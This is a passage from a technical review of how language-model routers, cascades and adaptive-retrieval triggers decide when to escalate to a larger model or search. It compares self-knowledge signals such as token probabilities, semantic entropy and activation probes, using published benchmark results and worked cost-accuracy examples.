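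The simplest way to predict the reward is nearest-neighbour voting. The router converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the most similar queries on record, perhaps 100 of them, and averages each model's results on them. If the small model got 62 of the 100 right, its predicted reward is 0.62. Wang and colleagues used a similar record of known and unknown questions for adaptive retrieval, but this one covers several models. Building the record takes a lot of computation. RouterBench, a standard dataset for testing routers, has results from 11 models on 34,771 prompts, and a new model has to answer the recorded prompts before the router can choose it.

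Torti and colleagues found that neighbour voting matched or beat many routers that are more complex on queries similar to those on record. An even simpler rule, which is told which dataset a query comes from and uses the model that did best on that dataset on average, was also competitive. This suggests that these routers mostly learn to recognise the type of task. *LLMRank* (2025) reports a more extreme version of the problem, in which many existing routers send most queries to the single best model at a given cost.

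Some routers use a model's internal activations instead of a text embedding. Torti and colleagues run the query through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, up to its 21st layer, without generating any text. They use the activations at the query's last word fragment as its embedding and apply the same voting rule. They use Qwen whichever models the router is choosing between, so its activations describe the query and aren't the candidates' own signals. The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained read the activations of the model that would answer, as does the ProbeDirichlet router of Wu and colleagues, which averages information from all the small model's layers.

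### Judging an answer the small model has written

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) train a separate model to score the small model's answer. They collect answers to labelled questions and fine-tune DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than those it scores, to predict from the question and the answer whether the answer is correct. The system calls the models one after another and stops at the first answer whose score passes that model's threshold. An optimiser jointly chooses the models, their order and their thresholds to get the highest accuracy on the training questions for a given average budget.

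In their main example, the task is to read a financial headline and classify what it reports about the price of gold. With a budget of one-fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimiser built this cascade:

1. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, answers first, and the system accepts its answer if the score is above 0.96.
2. Otherwise J1-L, a model from the company AI21, answers, and the system accepts its answer if the score is above 0.37.
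3. Otherwise GPT-4 answers.

The second threshold is so low that, if the scores were calibrated, the system would accept some answers that were more likely wrong than right. This may just mean that the next call isn't worth its price, since the optimiser sets the thresholds to fit the budget as well as to catch mistakes.

This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy could improve because, on up to 6% of the headlines, a cheap model was right when GPT-4 was wrong. Matching GPT-4's accuracy saved 98%, the paper's best-known figure. On the other two datasets, legal sentences and questions about passages, matching the best single model saved 73% and 59%. Chen and colleagues point out that the training examples need to come from the same distribution as the queries the cascade will face, or a similar one.

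AutoMix, a system by Aggarwal and colleagues, has a small model check its own answers to questions about a text, such as a story or a research paper. After the model answers, the system shows it the text, the question and the answer, and asks several times whether the answer is correct. The score is the share of replies that mark the answer correct, so three out of eight gives 0.375. In one example, the text says that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong first drank tea in about 2737 BC. Llama-2 13B answered that he drank it in 1990, but when it checked this answer, it marked it incorrect because the text doesn't mention 1990.

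The simple version of AutoMix sends a question to the larger model when the score is below a threshold. A second version treats the score as unreliable evidence of how well each model would answer the question, which the system can't observe directly. It uses as few as 50 graded examples to estimate how often each score occurs with each combination of results. It then chooses the action with the best expected balance of quality and cost, using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for making decisions with unreliable information. On questions about research papers, with Mistral-7B as the small model, low scores often marked questions neither model could answer, so the system learned to keep the small model's answer to these questions instead of paying for GPT-4.

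Because AutoMix compares an answer with a text in the prompt, it tests careful reading as well as self-knowledge. Aggarwal and colleagues say that the design doesn't cover factual questions without a text, where the model would have to check its answer against its own memory.

The most common signal in cascades is the probability the small model gives its own answer. If it gives the four options in a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, its score is 0.45, and a system with a threshold of 0.6 sends the query to the larger model. For longer answers, multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens lowers the score as the answer gets longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.77, and fifty such tokens give 0.08, although the model was equally sure of every token. Averaging removes this bias but can hide the model's uncertainty about an important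 token. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, perhaps a date, has 0.30, the geometric average is still 0.97. According to *RouteLMT* (2026), a paper on choosing models for translation, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed this length bias and found that a rule trained on the separate token probabilities gives a better trade-off between quality and cost.

Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, apply the small model's output layer to several of its intermediate layers to see how the probability of each answer option changes as the model processes the question. An option that leads from an early layer may be a safer answer than one that takes the lead only at the last layer. A small classifier uses these probabilities, along with another small model's estimate of how confident the large model would be, to decide whether to escalate the question.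 On multiple-choice questions with Llama-2 13B and 70B, this reduced the number of escalated questions by up to 42.5%.

A cascade can use agreement between answers as adaptive retrieval does, but when the small model's attempts disagree, it sends the query to a larger model instead of retrieving. The extra attempts add computation to every query, including those that stay with the small model.

A designer can also train the small model to state its confidence. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites work by Chuang and colleagues (2025) in which models learn an explicit confidence signal for deciding when to escalate a query. In this kind of training, the small model answers questions with known answers, and the researchers fine-tune it to follow each right answer with a "confident" marker and each wrong one with an "unsure" marker. The probability of the "confident" marker then becomes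 the score. Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) predictor similarly, except that the model estimates P(IK) before it answers.

### Whose knowledge the score measures

These designs differ in how much they reveal about self-knowledge. If swapping only the small model for another would leave a query's score the same, the score can't come from the small model's self-knowledge.

| Design | Source of the score | Does the score change with the small model? | What a bad decision suggests |
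|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM | A separate model reads the query | No | The router misjudged the query |
| Neighbour voting | Recorded results on similar queries | Only if someone replaces the record | The record has no good match |
| FrugalGPT | A separate model reads the query and the answer | Yes, because the answer changes | The separate model misjudged the answer |
| AutoMix | The small model's verdicts on its own answer | Yes | Poor self-knowledge or poor reading of the text |
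| Token probabilities, agreement, stated confidence | The small model's own output | Yes | Poor self-knowledge, or output that doesn't show it |
| Probe on the small model | The small model's own activations | Yes | Poor self-knowledge, or a probe that can't read it |

Ong and colleagues tested their routers on new pairs of models without retraining the routers. They replaced GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B with Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, and then with Llama 3.1 70B and 8B. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, the similarity-weighted router scored 0.759 with the original pair, 0.772 with the Claude pair and 0.767 with the Llama pair, where choosing at random scores about 0.5. These results are encouraging for a designer who wants to change models without retraining the router. They also show that the router learned which queries tend to need a stronger model, because it had no information about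 what Claude 3 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 8B knows.

Routing results are evidence about a small model's self-knowledge only when the routing score comes from that model. A router that reads only the query can fail on legal questions because its training data had few of them, even if the small model could have told which ones it could answer. Such a router can also succeed when the small model has no self-knowledge.

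Wu and colleagues compared how well scores from both groups predicted whether the small model would be right. The test queries came from the same datasets as the training queries. The table gives the average AUROC over three datasets.

| Score | Source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token probabilities | Small model's output | 0.49 |
| Asking the model about itself | Small model's output | 0.50 |
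| Semantic entropy | Small model's repeated answers | 0.57 |
| Classifier on a text embedding | Query only | 0.59 |
| ProbeDirichlet | Small model's activations | 0.69 |

The small model's output was a poor guide to its success. Two of the scores were no better than guessing, and an embedding classifier that never used the small model at run time did slightly better than semantic entropy. ProbeDirichlet, Wu and colleagues' own method, reads the small model's activations and scored 0.10 higher than the embedding classifier. The two methods also differ in design, so the gap isn't an exact measure of self-knowledge, but it suggests that the small model holds information about its own chances of success that the text of the query doesn't provide.

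Some newer systems route queries without computing a separate score. In *Router-R1*, Zhang, Feng and You (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer a question itself or send parts of it to larger models, up to four times. The reward is a weighted sum of correctness, with weight 1 − α, and low cost, with weight α (a separate setting from RouteLLM's threshold). Zhang and colleagues take the model's ability to answer simple questions without help as a sign that it can judge when it needs help. But they set α to 0 in their main experiment, so the model got no reward for avoiding unnecessary calls. Its decisions to call larger models are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, as are the decisions of a search agent that isn't penalized for searching.

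### The cost-accuracy curve

The cost-accuracy curve plots the system's accuracy at each threshold against the share of queries that the large model answers. Choosing those queries at random gives a straight line between the two models' accuracies. If the small model gets 60% right and the large one 80%, sending a random half to the large model gives 70%. A useful score produces a curve above this line.

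Researchers have proposed several ways to summarise the curve in one number:

- The *performance gap recovered* is (system − small) / (large − small), where each term is an accuracy. A system at 74% in the example has recovered 14 of the 20 points, or 70% of the gap.
- The *average performance gap recovered* (APGR) is the mean of that figure over ten evenly spaced call rates. Random escalation scores about 0.5, and this is the measure that Ong and colleagues used when they changed models.
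- The *call-performance threshold* (CPT) is the smallest share of queries the system has to send to the large model to recover a given part of the gap.
- The *incremental benefit per cost* (IBC), from Aggarwal and colleagues, is the accuracy gained over the small model divided by the extra money spent. They report the percentage by which it beats the same ratio for always using the large model.

When a study compares routers with cascades, incremental benefit per cost is fairer to routers than the call rate, which leaves out a cascade's cost of running the small model and checking its answer. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit and the large one 60, with accuracies of 60% and 80%. Always using the large model gains 20 points for 59 extra units, or 0.34 points per unit. A cascade that reaches 72% at a cost of 20 units gains 12 points for 19 extra units, or 0.63 per unit, which is 86% better.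 In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, the second version of AutoMix beat the baseline in all 15 combinations of small model and dataset, by 8.5% to 157%. FrugalGPT was worse than the baseline in four of them.

Comparing two routers at a single threshold can mislead because their performance curves can cross. Ong and colleagues' MT Bench results for routers trained only on Arena votes are an example. To recover half the performance gap between Mixtral and GPT-4, the matrix-factorisation router sent 25% of queries to GPT-4, and the similarity-weighted router sent 38%. To recover 80% of the gap, they sent 74% and 59% respectively. A designer with a tight budget would choose matrix factorisation, and one who needed high quality would choose the similarity-weighted router. Their APGRs, 0.580 and 0.610, don't show that the better choice depends on the budget and the quality needed.

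Wu and colleagues therefore report separate averages for three parts of the curve. The first is the mean accuracy at low call rates, for designers with small budgets. The second covers the high-accuracy part of the curve, where a router scores better if it reaches that accuracy with fewer calls to the large model. The third covers the region in between.

Savings reported at a single threshold also depend on the baseline. Ong and colleagues report that their best router cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on MT Bench while keeping 95% of GPT-4's quality. That factor is relative to random routing, which had to send 49.0% of queries to GPT-4 to reach the same quality, while the router sent 13.4%. The 95% corresponds to a score of 8.8, against 9.3 for GPT-4, and marks the point where the router has recovered half the gap between the smaller model, Mixtral, and GPT-4. Mixtral alone would therefore score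 about 8.3, so sending it every query would already have kept 89% of GPT-4's quality.

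## Should the score predict failure, or whether help will fix it?

Calling for help pays off only when the help turns a wrong answer into a right one. A knowledge score tracks something narrower, the chance that the model will be right on its own. The rule that gets the most right answers for the money compares that chance with the chance of success after getting help:

*help if P(correct with help) − P(correct without help) > price of help.*

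The price converts the cost of the help into accuracy, as λ does in the rule for choosing among many models. If a right answer is worth 10 cents and a call to the large model costs 2 cents, the price is 0.2, and the call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose the small model has a 20% chance of answering one query correctly and the large model 30%, while on another query the chances are 60% and 90%. The small model is more likely to fail on the first query, but the system should escalate only the second, where the gain is 30 points instead of 10.

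Self-knowledge supplies only the second term, P(correct without help). The first depends on the large model, or on the search engine and its documents, and the small model has no direct information about either. If help were equally likely to succeed on every query, ranking queries by risk of failure would be the same as ranking them by expected gain from help. This is nearly the case when the large model is almost always right. The two rankings differ when some queries are too hard for both models, or when the large model wrongly answers queries that the small one had right.

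Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, write the gain from escalation as the probability of a rescue minus the probability of harm. They prove that a system limited to a fixed number of calls should escalate the queries with the largest expected gain. If a policy escalates a query with a smaller expected gain than one it leaves alone, swapping the two raises the expected number of right answers. Repeating such swaps leads to a policy that escalates queries in order of gain.

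### What perfect self-knowledge would achieve

Take 1,000 queries, of which the small model gets 600 right and the large model 800.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Small model wrong | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Only the 250 queries in the lower left benefit from escalation. A router that perfectly predicted small-model failure would also escalate the 150 queries that neither model can answer.

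| Policy | Queries escalated | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 600 |
| Escalate 400 at random | 400 | 680 |
| Escalate every small-model failure | 400 | 850 |
| Escalate every query the large model would fix | 250 | 850 |
| Always use the large model | 1,000 | 800 |

Perfectly predicting the small model's failures gives the highest possible accuracy but leads to 150 useless calls to the large model. If the small model costs 1 cent per query and the large one 20 cents, these calls add $30 to a bill that would otherwise be $60. The difference matters more when calls are limited. With only 250 calls, the failure predictor has no way to choose among the 400 failures, so on average only 156 calls go to queries the large model can fix, and the system gets 756 right answers instead of 850.

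The same problem lowers the AUROC when researchers score a signal against benefit. A perfect failure predictor ranks the 250 fixable queries above the 600 that the small model gets right but ties them with the 150 hopeless ones. With ties counted as half, its AUROC for benefit is (600 + 75) / 750 = 0.90. A signal can therefore score below 1 on this measure even if the model knows exactly which queries it will get wrong.

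Wang and colleagues tested what changing the target does in practice. Their small model, Qwen3-4B, got 61.8% of the held-out multiple-choice questions right, and their large model, Qwen3-8B, got 68.9%. The larger model rescued 12.4% of the questions and harmed 5.3%. They trained small classifiers on the same information from Qwen3-4B, such as its answer probabilities and the length of the prompt, but gave them different things to predict. With a quarter of the questions escalated, the results were:

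| Score used to choose questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Entropy of the answer probabilities | 65.2% |
| Predicted small-model failure | 66.1% |
| Predicted rescue | 66.5% |
| Predicted rescue minus predicted harm | 67.6% |

Predicting benefit instead of failure added 1.5 points. Some of the paper's other figures conflict with its counts of rescues, so the size of the gain needs confirming. Cascading this pair of models can also save little time, because Qwen3-4B took 12.8 milliseconds per question and Qwen3-8B took 19.6. A cascade that escalates more than about 35% of questions is slower than sending everything to Qwen3-8B.

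Other evidence suggests that the large model's ability matters as much as the small model's signal. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), which used semantic entropy to route between models, the larger model's accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether routing worked. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) tested agents that can pass single steps of a task to a stronger model, and the share of failed steps that the stronger model fixed varied sharply with the type of failure. A designer can check whether the large model helps by separating the escalated cases from the rest. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which studies automatic grading of students' work, compares both models with human graders on the escalated cases. Routing improves the grades only if the small model does worse on these cases than on those it keeps, and the large model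 does better on them than the small one did.

### Three targets for one signal

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, score the same signals against three separate targets:

- Benefit: the small model is wrong and the large model is right.
- Small-model failure: the small model is wrong, whatever the large model does.
- Large-model success: the large model is right.

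The Cisco researchers' main signal is a simplified form of semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers per question. It compares only the short final answers and uses only the share of answers in each group, whereas the original method also weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them. The researchers say their version is closer to a simple check of whether the answers agree.

The main test used 250 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with Gemma-3 1B as the small model and Gemma-3 12B as the large one. The small model got 37.2% right and the large one 48.4%. These scores are low for school problems, and the limit of 256 tokens per answer may have cut some solutions short.

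| Signal | AUROC for benefit | AUROC for small-model failure | AUROC for large-model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.734 | 0.871 | 0.639 |
| Token probabilities | 0.648 | 0.647 | 0.490 |
| Entropy and token probabilities combined | 0.749 | 0.852 | 0.608 |
| Number of steps in the reference solution | 0.522 | 0.649 | 0.633 |

(The last column uses failure instead of success so that a high score means trouble in all three.)

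The AUROC drops from 0.871 for predicting small-model failure to 0.734 for predicting benefit, which is about what the mix of questions would produce. The small model answered 37.2% of the questions correctly, the large model could fix another 20.0%, and neither could answer the remaining 42.8%. A score that perfectly separated the small model's right and wrong answers, but couldn't tell its fixable failures from the rest, would have an AUROC for benefit of (37.2 + 21.4) / 80 = 0.73. Semantic entropy matched this with imperfect separation, which would suggest it carries some information about which failures the large model could fix. But this may be luck, because a repeat on the same 250 questions gave 0.682, and a different set of 150 gave 0.648. The AUROC for small-model failure was much steadier, at 0.862 and 0.863.

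The signal still improved routing. When the system escalated 56% of the questions, it got 52.8% of all questions right, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for always using the large model. This 9.3-point gain over random escalation was the largest at any threshold, but Pishehvar and colleagues measured every threshold on the same 250 questions, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. At that threshold the system found about nine-tenths of the fixable questions, but over half of its calls to the large model went to questions that neither model got right.

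A signal trained to predict benefit might avoid some of these calls. In a separate experiment with Gemma-3 270M and 4B, Pishehvar and colleagues trained a hidden-state probe on the small model to predict whether the large model would fix its answer. The AUROC for benefit rose from 0.733 with semantic entropy alone to 0.895 with the probe added. The small model's activations plausibly hold information about the type of question, and so about the large model's chances of answering it correctly. However, the test set had 26 arithmetic questions, and the researchers used it to compare successive versions of the signal. They also didn't compare the signal with question difficulty, a check that invalidated another of their arithmetic results.

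### The difficulty baseline

The other result came from arithmetic problems that Pishehvar and colleagues generated themselves, with more digits and more operations in the harder ones. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers per question, predicted small-model failure with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run on 96 problems and 0.867 in another. They first accepted this as a success. They then found that multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) can read from the question, predicted failure about as well, with AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830.

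They therefore recommend comparing every signal with a difficulty baseline, a score based only on how hard the question is. The two semantic-entropy figures also show how much chance affects such tests, since the two runs used the same problems and models and differed only in the small model's random word choices. The researchers treat AUROC differences below about 0.04 as noise. Their earlier pilot on 15 problems had given 0.929.

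A plain difficulty score is a weak baseline for predicting benefit, because benefit doesn't rise steadily with difficulty. The small model can answer the easiest questions and neither model can answer the hardest, so escalation helps most in between. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measured this with GPT-5.4 as the large model and the average of two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B, as the small one. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-5.4's advantage was 47 percentage points in the hardest group, 77 in the next, 40 in the next and −2 in the easiest. The small models scored 0% in the hardest group and 100% in the easiest, so the gain in the easiest group could only be zero or negative. The groups were small, with 15 questions in each of the two hardest. But even the hardest group gained a lot, which shows how a strong large model narrows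 the difference between predicting failure and predicting benefit.

Pishehvar and colleagues handle this with a second version of the baseline. It scores each question by the share of similarly difficult questions, usually eight, that escalation fixed. This can represent a peak at middle difficulty, but an estimate from so few questions is noisy. On GSM8K it did worse than the plain version, scoring 0.499 for predicting benefit and 0.558 for predicting small-model failure. They recommend calculating both versions and requiring a signal to beat the better one.

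Semantic entropy passed this test on GSM8K, where it beat the baseline, the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, by 0.22 at predicting small-model failure. The researchers count this as strong evidence because a working system couldn't use that baseline without already having the solution. But the baseline is a rough measure of difficulty, with an AUROC of only 0.649 for small-model failure. A classifier trained on the text of the questions would be a stronger baseline, and in Wu and colleagues' tests on other datasets, one slightly outperformed semantic entropy. The GSM8K result shows that disagreement among the model's answers reflects more than the length of the solution, but not that it reflects more than could be predicted from the question alone.

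### Headroom, and questions neither model can answer

Pishehvar and colleagues recommend checking the headroom before testing a signal. The headroom over always using the large model equals the harm rate, which is the share of questions that only the small model gets right. In the worked example this is 50 queries in 1,000, or 5 points. A wide accuracy gap between the models doesn't guarantee much headroom. On the generated arithmetic problems, the small model got 38.5% right and the large one 65.6%, but the headroom was only 2.1 points, compared with 8.8 on GSM8K.

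This check covers only accuracy, but a router can be useful even when there is no headroom. Suppose the large model gets 800 of 1,000 queries right, including all 600 that the small model can answer. The headroom is zero, but a perfect predictor of benefit would match the large model's accuracy with 200 calls to it instead of 1,000. A designer who wants to cut costs should therefore compare the policies after subtracting the price of the calls.

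PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure people and things, gave the clearest case of failures that a larger model couldn't fix. In small preliminary tests, Gemma-3 12B got 28% right and Gemma-3 1B got 12%. The smaller model got no question right that the larger one missed, so both were wrong on 72%. Pishehvar and colleagues stopped there, concluding that the models lacked the facts and that the system needed to retrieve documents rather than escalate to a larger model.

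Their conclusion is right for most of the questions, but the figures imply that the larger model corrected the small model's answer on 16% of them. A perfect predictor of small-model failure would escalate 88% of the questions, and fewer than one in five of those calls would help. Predicting benefit perfectly would match the larger model's accuracy while escalating only the 16%.

A grading error had also made the models look worse than they were. The software checked only the last sentence of each response, so it marked a response wrong if the answer came earlier. Correcting this raised the 12B model's accuracy from 12% to 28% and the 1B model's from 4% to 12%. Errors like this change the benefit labels as well as the accuracy, because each label depends on the grades of two answers.

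### The cost of sampling

With semantic entropy, the small model's part of a cascade's cost is multiplied by the number of samples. If the system samples *k* answers, escalates a share *w* of the questions, and the large model costs *g* times as much per answer as the small one, the average cost is

*k + w × g,*

compared with *g* for always calling the large model. Routing is therefore cheaper only if *g* is greater than *k* / (1 − *w*). With ten samples and 56% escalation, the large model has to cost about 23 times as much as the small one. Gemma-3 12B has about 12 times as many parameters as Gemma-3 1B. Using that ratio as the price, Pishehvar and colleagues put the cost of routing at 16.7 units per question and the cost of always calling the large model at 12.

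This changes how to interpret the nine-point gain over random escalation, because the random policy made the same number of calls to the large model but wouldn't have needed ten samples per question. Sending every question to the large model would cost 28% less than the sampling-based policy and be 4.4 points less accurate.

Fewer samples improve the result. When the researchers repeated the test, the AUROC for small-model failure was 0.862 with ten samples, 0.865 with five and 0.791 with three. Some of the settings they tried were:

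| Samples | Signal | Share escalated | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
| 5 | Entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 5 | Entropy and token probabilities | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 3 | Entropy and token probabilities | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| None | Always use the large model | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |

With five samples, routing was cheaper and more accurate than always using the large model. The accuracy gains are small: 52.0% is nine more right answers out of 250 than the large model alone, and 50.8% is six more. The 18% saving at 40% escalation is more convincing, but it uses parameter counts as a stand-in for real prices, which also depend on the hardware and on how the provider batches requests. The researchers also tried looking up stored results for similar questions, which removes the need to sample but gives a much weaker signal.

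Taking fewer samples also makes the small model less accurate, because the system uses the most common answer among the samples as the small model's answer. The small model was right on 39.2% of questions with ten samples and 31.2% with three. Part of the money spent on sampling therefore pays for better answers, in addition to the routing decision.

### When the help is a set of documents

The rule for retrieval is the same, except that the chance of being right with help depends on what the search engine returns. The documents can lack the answer, be about something else, or support a wrong answer. A model that correctly judges that it doesn't know something can't tell from that judgment which kind of documents it will get.

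Much of the harm that retrieval does on questions models can already answer comes from passages that don't contain the answer. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues tested GPT-3 on PopQA and looked at the questions it got right from memory but wrong with a retrieved paragraph. The top search result contained the answer for only 14% of these questions, most often because the document was about the wrong subject, such as another person with the same name. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found the same pattern across several search engines. Retrieval made models do worse on popular questions, but passages known to support the answer always helped.

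How much an irrelevant document hurts depends on the instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages it received. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. Even with the passages that the search engine normally returned, its accuracy was about six points lower than with no passages. For example, it could name the team Colin Kaepernick played for when it had no passages, but not when it received passages that didn't mention the team.

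A misleading document is more dangerous, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one and cite a source for it. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, then counted how often models switched to that answer on questions they had answered correctly without documents. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 switched on about 20% of these questions when the prompt told it to treat the documents as the primary source, and about 8% when the prompt allowed it to trust its own knowledge. Search-R1, the search agent trained with reinforcement learning, switched on at least 40% under both prompts. Zhou and colleagues planted the errors, so the figures measure the harm a misleading passage can do, not how often a search engine returns one.

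*Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model with 360 million parameters that looks up facts as it writes. Forcing a lookup on all 1,399 PopQA questions in the test fixed 101 answers and broke 63, a net gain of 2.7 points. With a perfect predictor of which answers a lookup would fix, the gain would have been 7.2 points.

For some questions, no search can help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Of that half, some were about the future, some rested on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some left out necessary information, such as which Georgia the user meant. A model should decline to answer these questions or ask for clarification. A score that predicts failure would trigger a search for many of them, because the model doesn't know the answer.

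Searching raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of correct refusals on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average. Computation per correct response doubled overall and rose for every model. In a separate test with o4-mini, answers stopped improving after about seven searches, but refusals kept getting worse as the researchers allowed up to 19.

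A system can also try to predict the gain from retrieval directly. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) uses a probe with one branch for each term of the benefit rule. One branch uses only the question to predict answer quality without documents, and the other uses the question and five retrieved passages to predict answer quality with them. The system uses the passages only if the second prediction is higher than the first, so any predicted gain is enough, regardless of the resources retrieval uses.

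On Natural Questions, with the open model Falcon-3-10B and a keyword search engine, the average score from an automatic judge was 0.380 without documents, 0.477 with them and 0.501 when the probe chose whether to use them. The oracle reached 0.558. The probe was less useful with better search. With keyword search, it closed between 4% and 41% of the gap between always using the documents and the oracle, across three datasets and three automatic quality measures. With a stronger search engine, the range was −4% to 18%.

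Dado and colleagues also tested statistics calculated from the question and the document collection before any search, and these had almost no correlation with the gain. Their best predictor compares answers generated with and without documents, which takes more computation than either policy alone. The probe doesn't need both answers, but it does need the passages, so it can keep bad documents from spoiling a good answer but can't avoid the search.

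## How accurate are retrieval triggers on the questions they were tuned for?

Researchers who propose a retrieval trigger usually choose their own model, search engine and test questions, so their published figures are hard to compare. In *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods directly. Eight were systems built for adaptive retrieval: Adaptive-RAG, FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR, three versions of Rowen, and IRCoT, which searches after each step of the model's reasoning until an answer appears. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty, such as the entropy of an answer's tokens or the agreement between several sampled answers.

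Every method used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, and searched Wikipedia with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keyword. The researchers took 500 test questions from each of six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA need one fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue require combining several.

Uneven tuning gave the uncertainty measures an advantage. For each measure, the researchers fitted five simple classifiers on training questions from the same dataset to decide from its score whether to search, then reported the classifier that gave the best answers. The eight purpose-built systems mostly kept the settings from their original papers.

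### What the researchers measured

Answer accuracy is the share of answers that contain the reference answer. This measure is lenient towards long answers. On Natural Questions, 49.4% of Rowen's answers contained the reference, but only 0.2% matched it exactly.

To measure self-knowledge, the researchers first had Llama answer every question without documents and marked each answer right or wrong. They then calculated an AUROC for how well each method's score separated the questions Llama got right from those it got wrong, and recorded how often each method wrongly treated a question as known or as unknown.

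The third measure was the number of searches and model calls per question. Of the three, only self-knowledge does not depend on the search engine, because the marking happens before any search.

### Accuracy and the gap to the oracle

The table gives answer accuracy. The "best" columns show whichever method won on that dataset.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Best uncertainty measure | Best of the eight systems | Oracle |
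|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.512 | 0.496 | 0.608 |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.298 | 0.360 |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.666 | 0.736 |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.438 | 0.460 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 0.456 | 0.500 |
| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.164 |

On Natural Questions, using the best uncertainty measure to decide when to search improved accuracy by 0.016 over always searching, or eight questions out of 500. The largest possible gain was 0.112, so the measure achieved about a seventh of it. It achieved about a quarter of the possible gain on TriviaQA, between 8% and 13% on SQuAD, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and none on MuSiQue.

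Even these gains are probably slightly overstated. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the winner came from 27 measures with five classifiers each. If the researchers compared the classifiers on the test questions, as their description seems to imply, some of the advantage is luck. The choice of classifier mattered. EigValLaplacian, which measures agreement between sampled answers, had the best average rank for accuracy (6.0) when each measure used its best classifier. Its rank fell to 11.7 when Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged over all five classifiers, and a plain average of the answer's probability came first.

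The oracle searched on 55% of Natural Questions and 36% of TriviaQA, exactly the shares that Llama got wrong without documents, and the same holds for the other four datasets. It therefore represents perfect self-knowledge but doesn't account for whether a search will help. On Natural Questions, its searches corrected the answers to 16.2% of all questions, so about seven in ten searches made no difference. An oracle that searched only when it would correct the answer would have reached the same accuracy with 16 searches per 100 questions instead of 55.

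Searching also made some correct answers wrong. On Natural Questions, always searching scored 0.112 below the oracle, so the documents spoiled the answers to 11.2% of all questions, a quarter of those Llama already had right. On TriviaQA, searching fixed 10.0% of answers and spoiled 12.6%, so always searching did worse than never searching. Llama knew TriviaQA best of the datasets, so searching had fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

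The same arithmetic explains why most triggers hardly ever skipped a search. On SQuAD, documents made about 27% of Llama's right answers wrong and corrected about 22% of its wrong ones. If those rates apply to every question, skipping the search improves accuracy only when the chance that Llama knows the answer is above 45%. Llama knew just 17.6% of the answers, so a score has to be very informative to identify questions above that threshold. The five uncertainty measures that the researchers examined most closely triggered a search on 95% to 100% of SQuAD questions, compared with 22% to 30% of TriviaQA questions, where Llama knew most of the answers.

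### The cost in calls

Uncertainty measures used far less computation than the purpose-built systems, with at most two model calls and one search per question. DRAGIN made four to six model calls and two to three searches, SeaKR made 10 to 15 model calls, and the combined version of Rowen made more than 50. On one graphics processor, DRAGIN ran for 18 hours and IRCoT for 36, while all the uncertainty estimates together took less than an hour.

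Moskvoretskii and colleagues also conclude that uncertainty measures are more efficient than constant searching, which is doubtful. Constant searching takes one model call and one search per question. On SQuAD, the best uncertainty measure made 0.96 searches per question but two model calls, because the model wrote a draft before the system decided whether to search. The published counts equal exactly one call plus one per search, so they seem to leave out the extra samples that agreement-based measures require. Lexical similarity, which compares the wording of several sampled answers, is listed at 1.6 calls on Natural Questions and must have needed more.

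### How well the scores recognised what Llama knew

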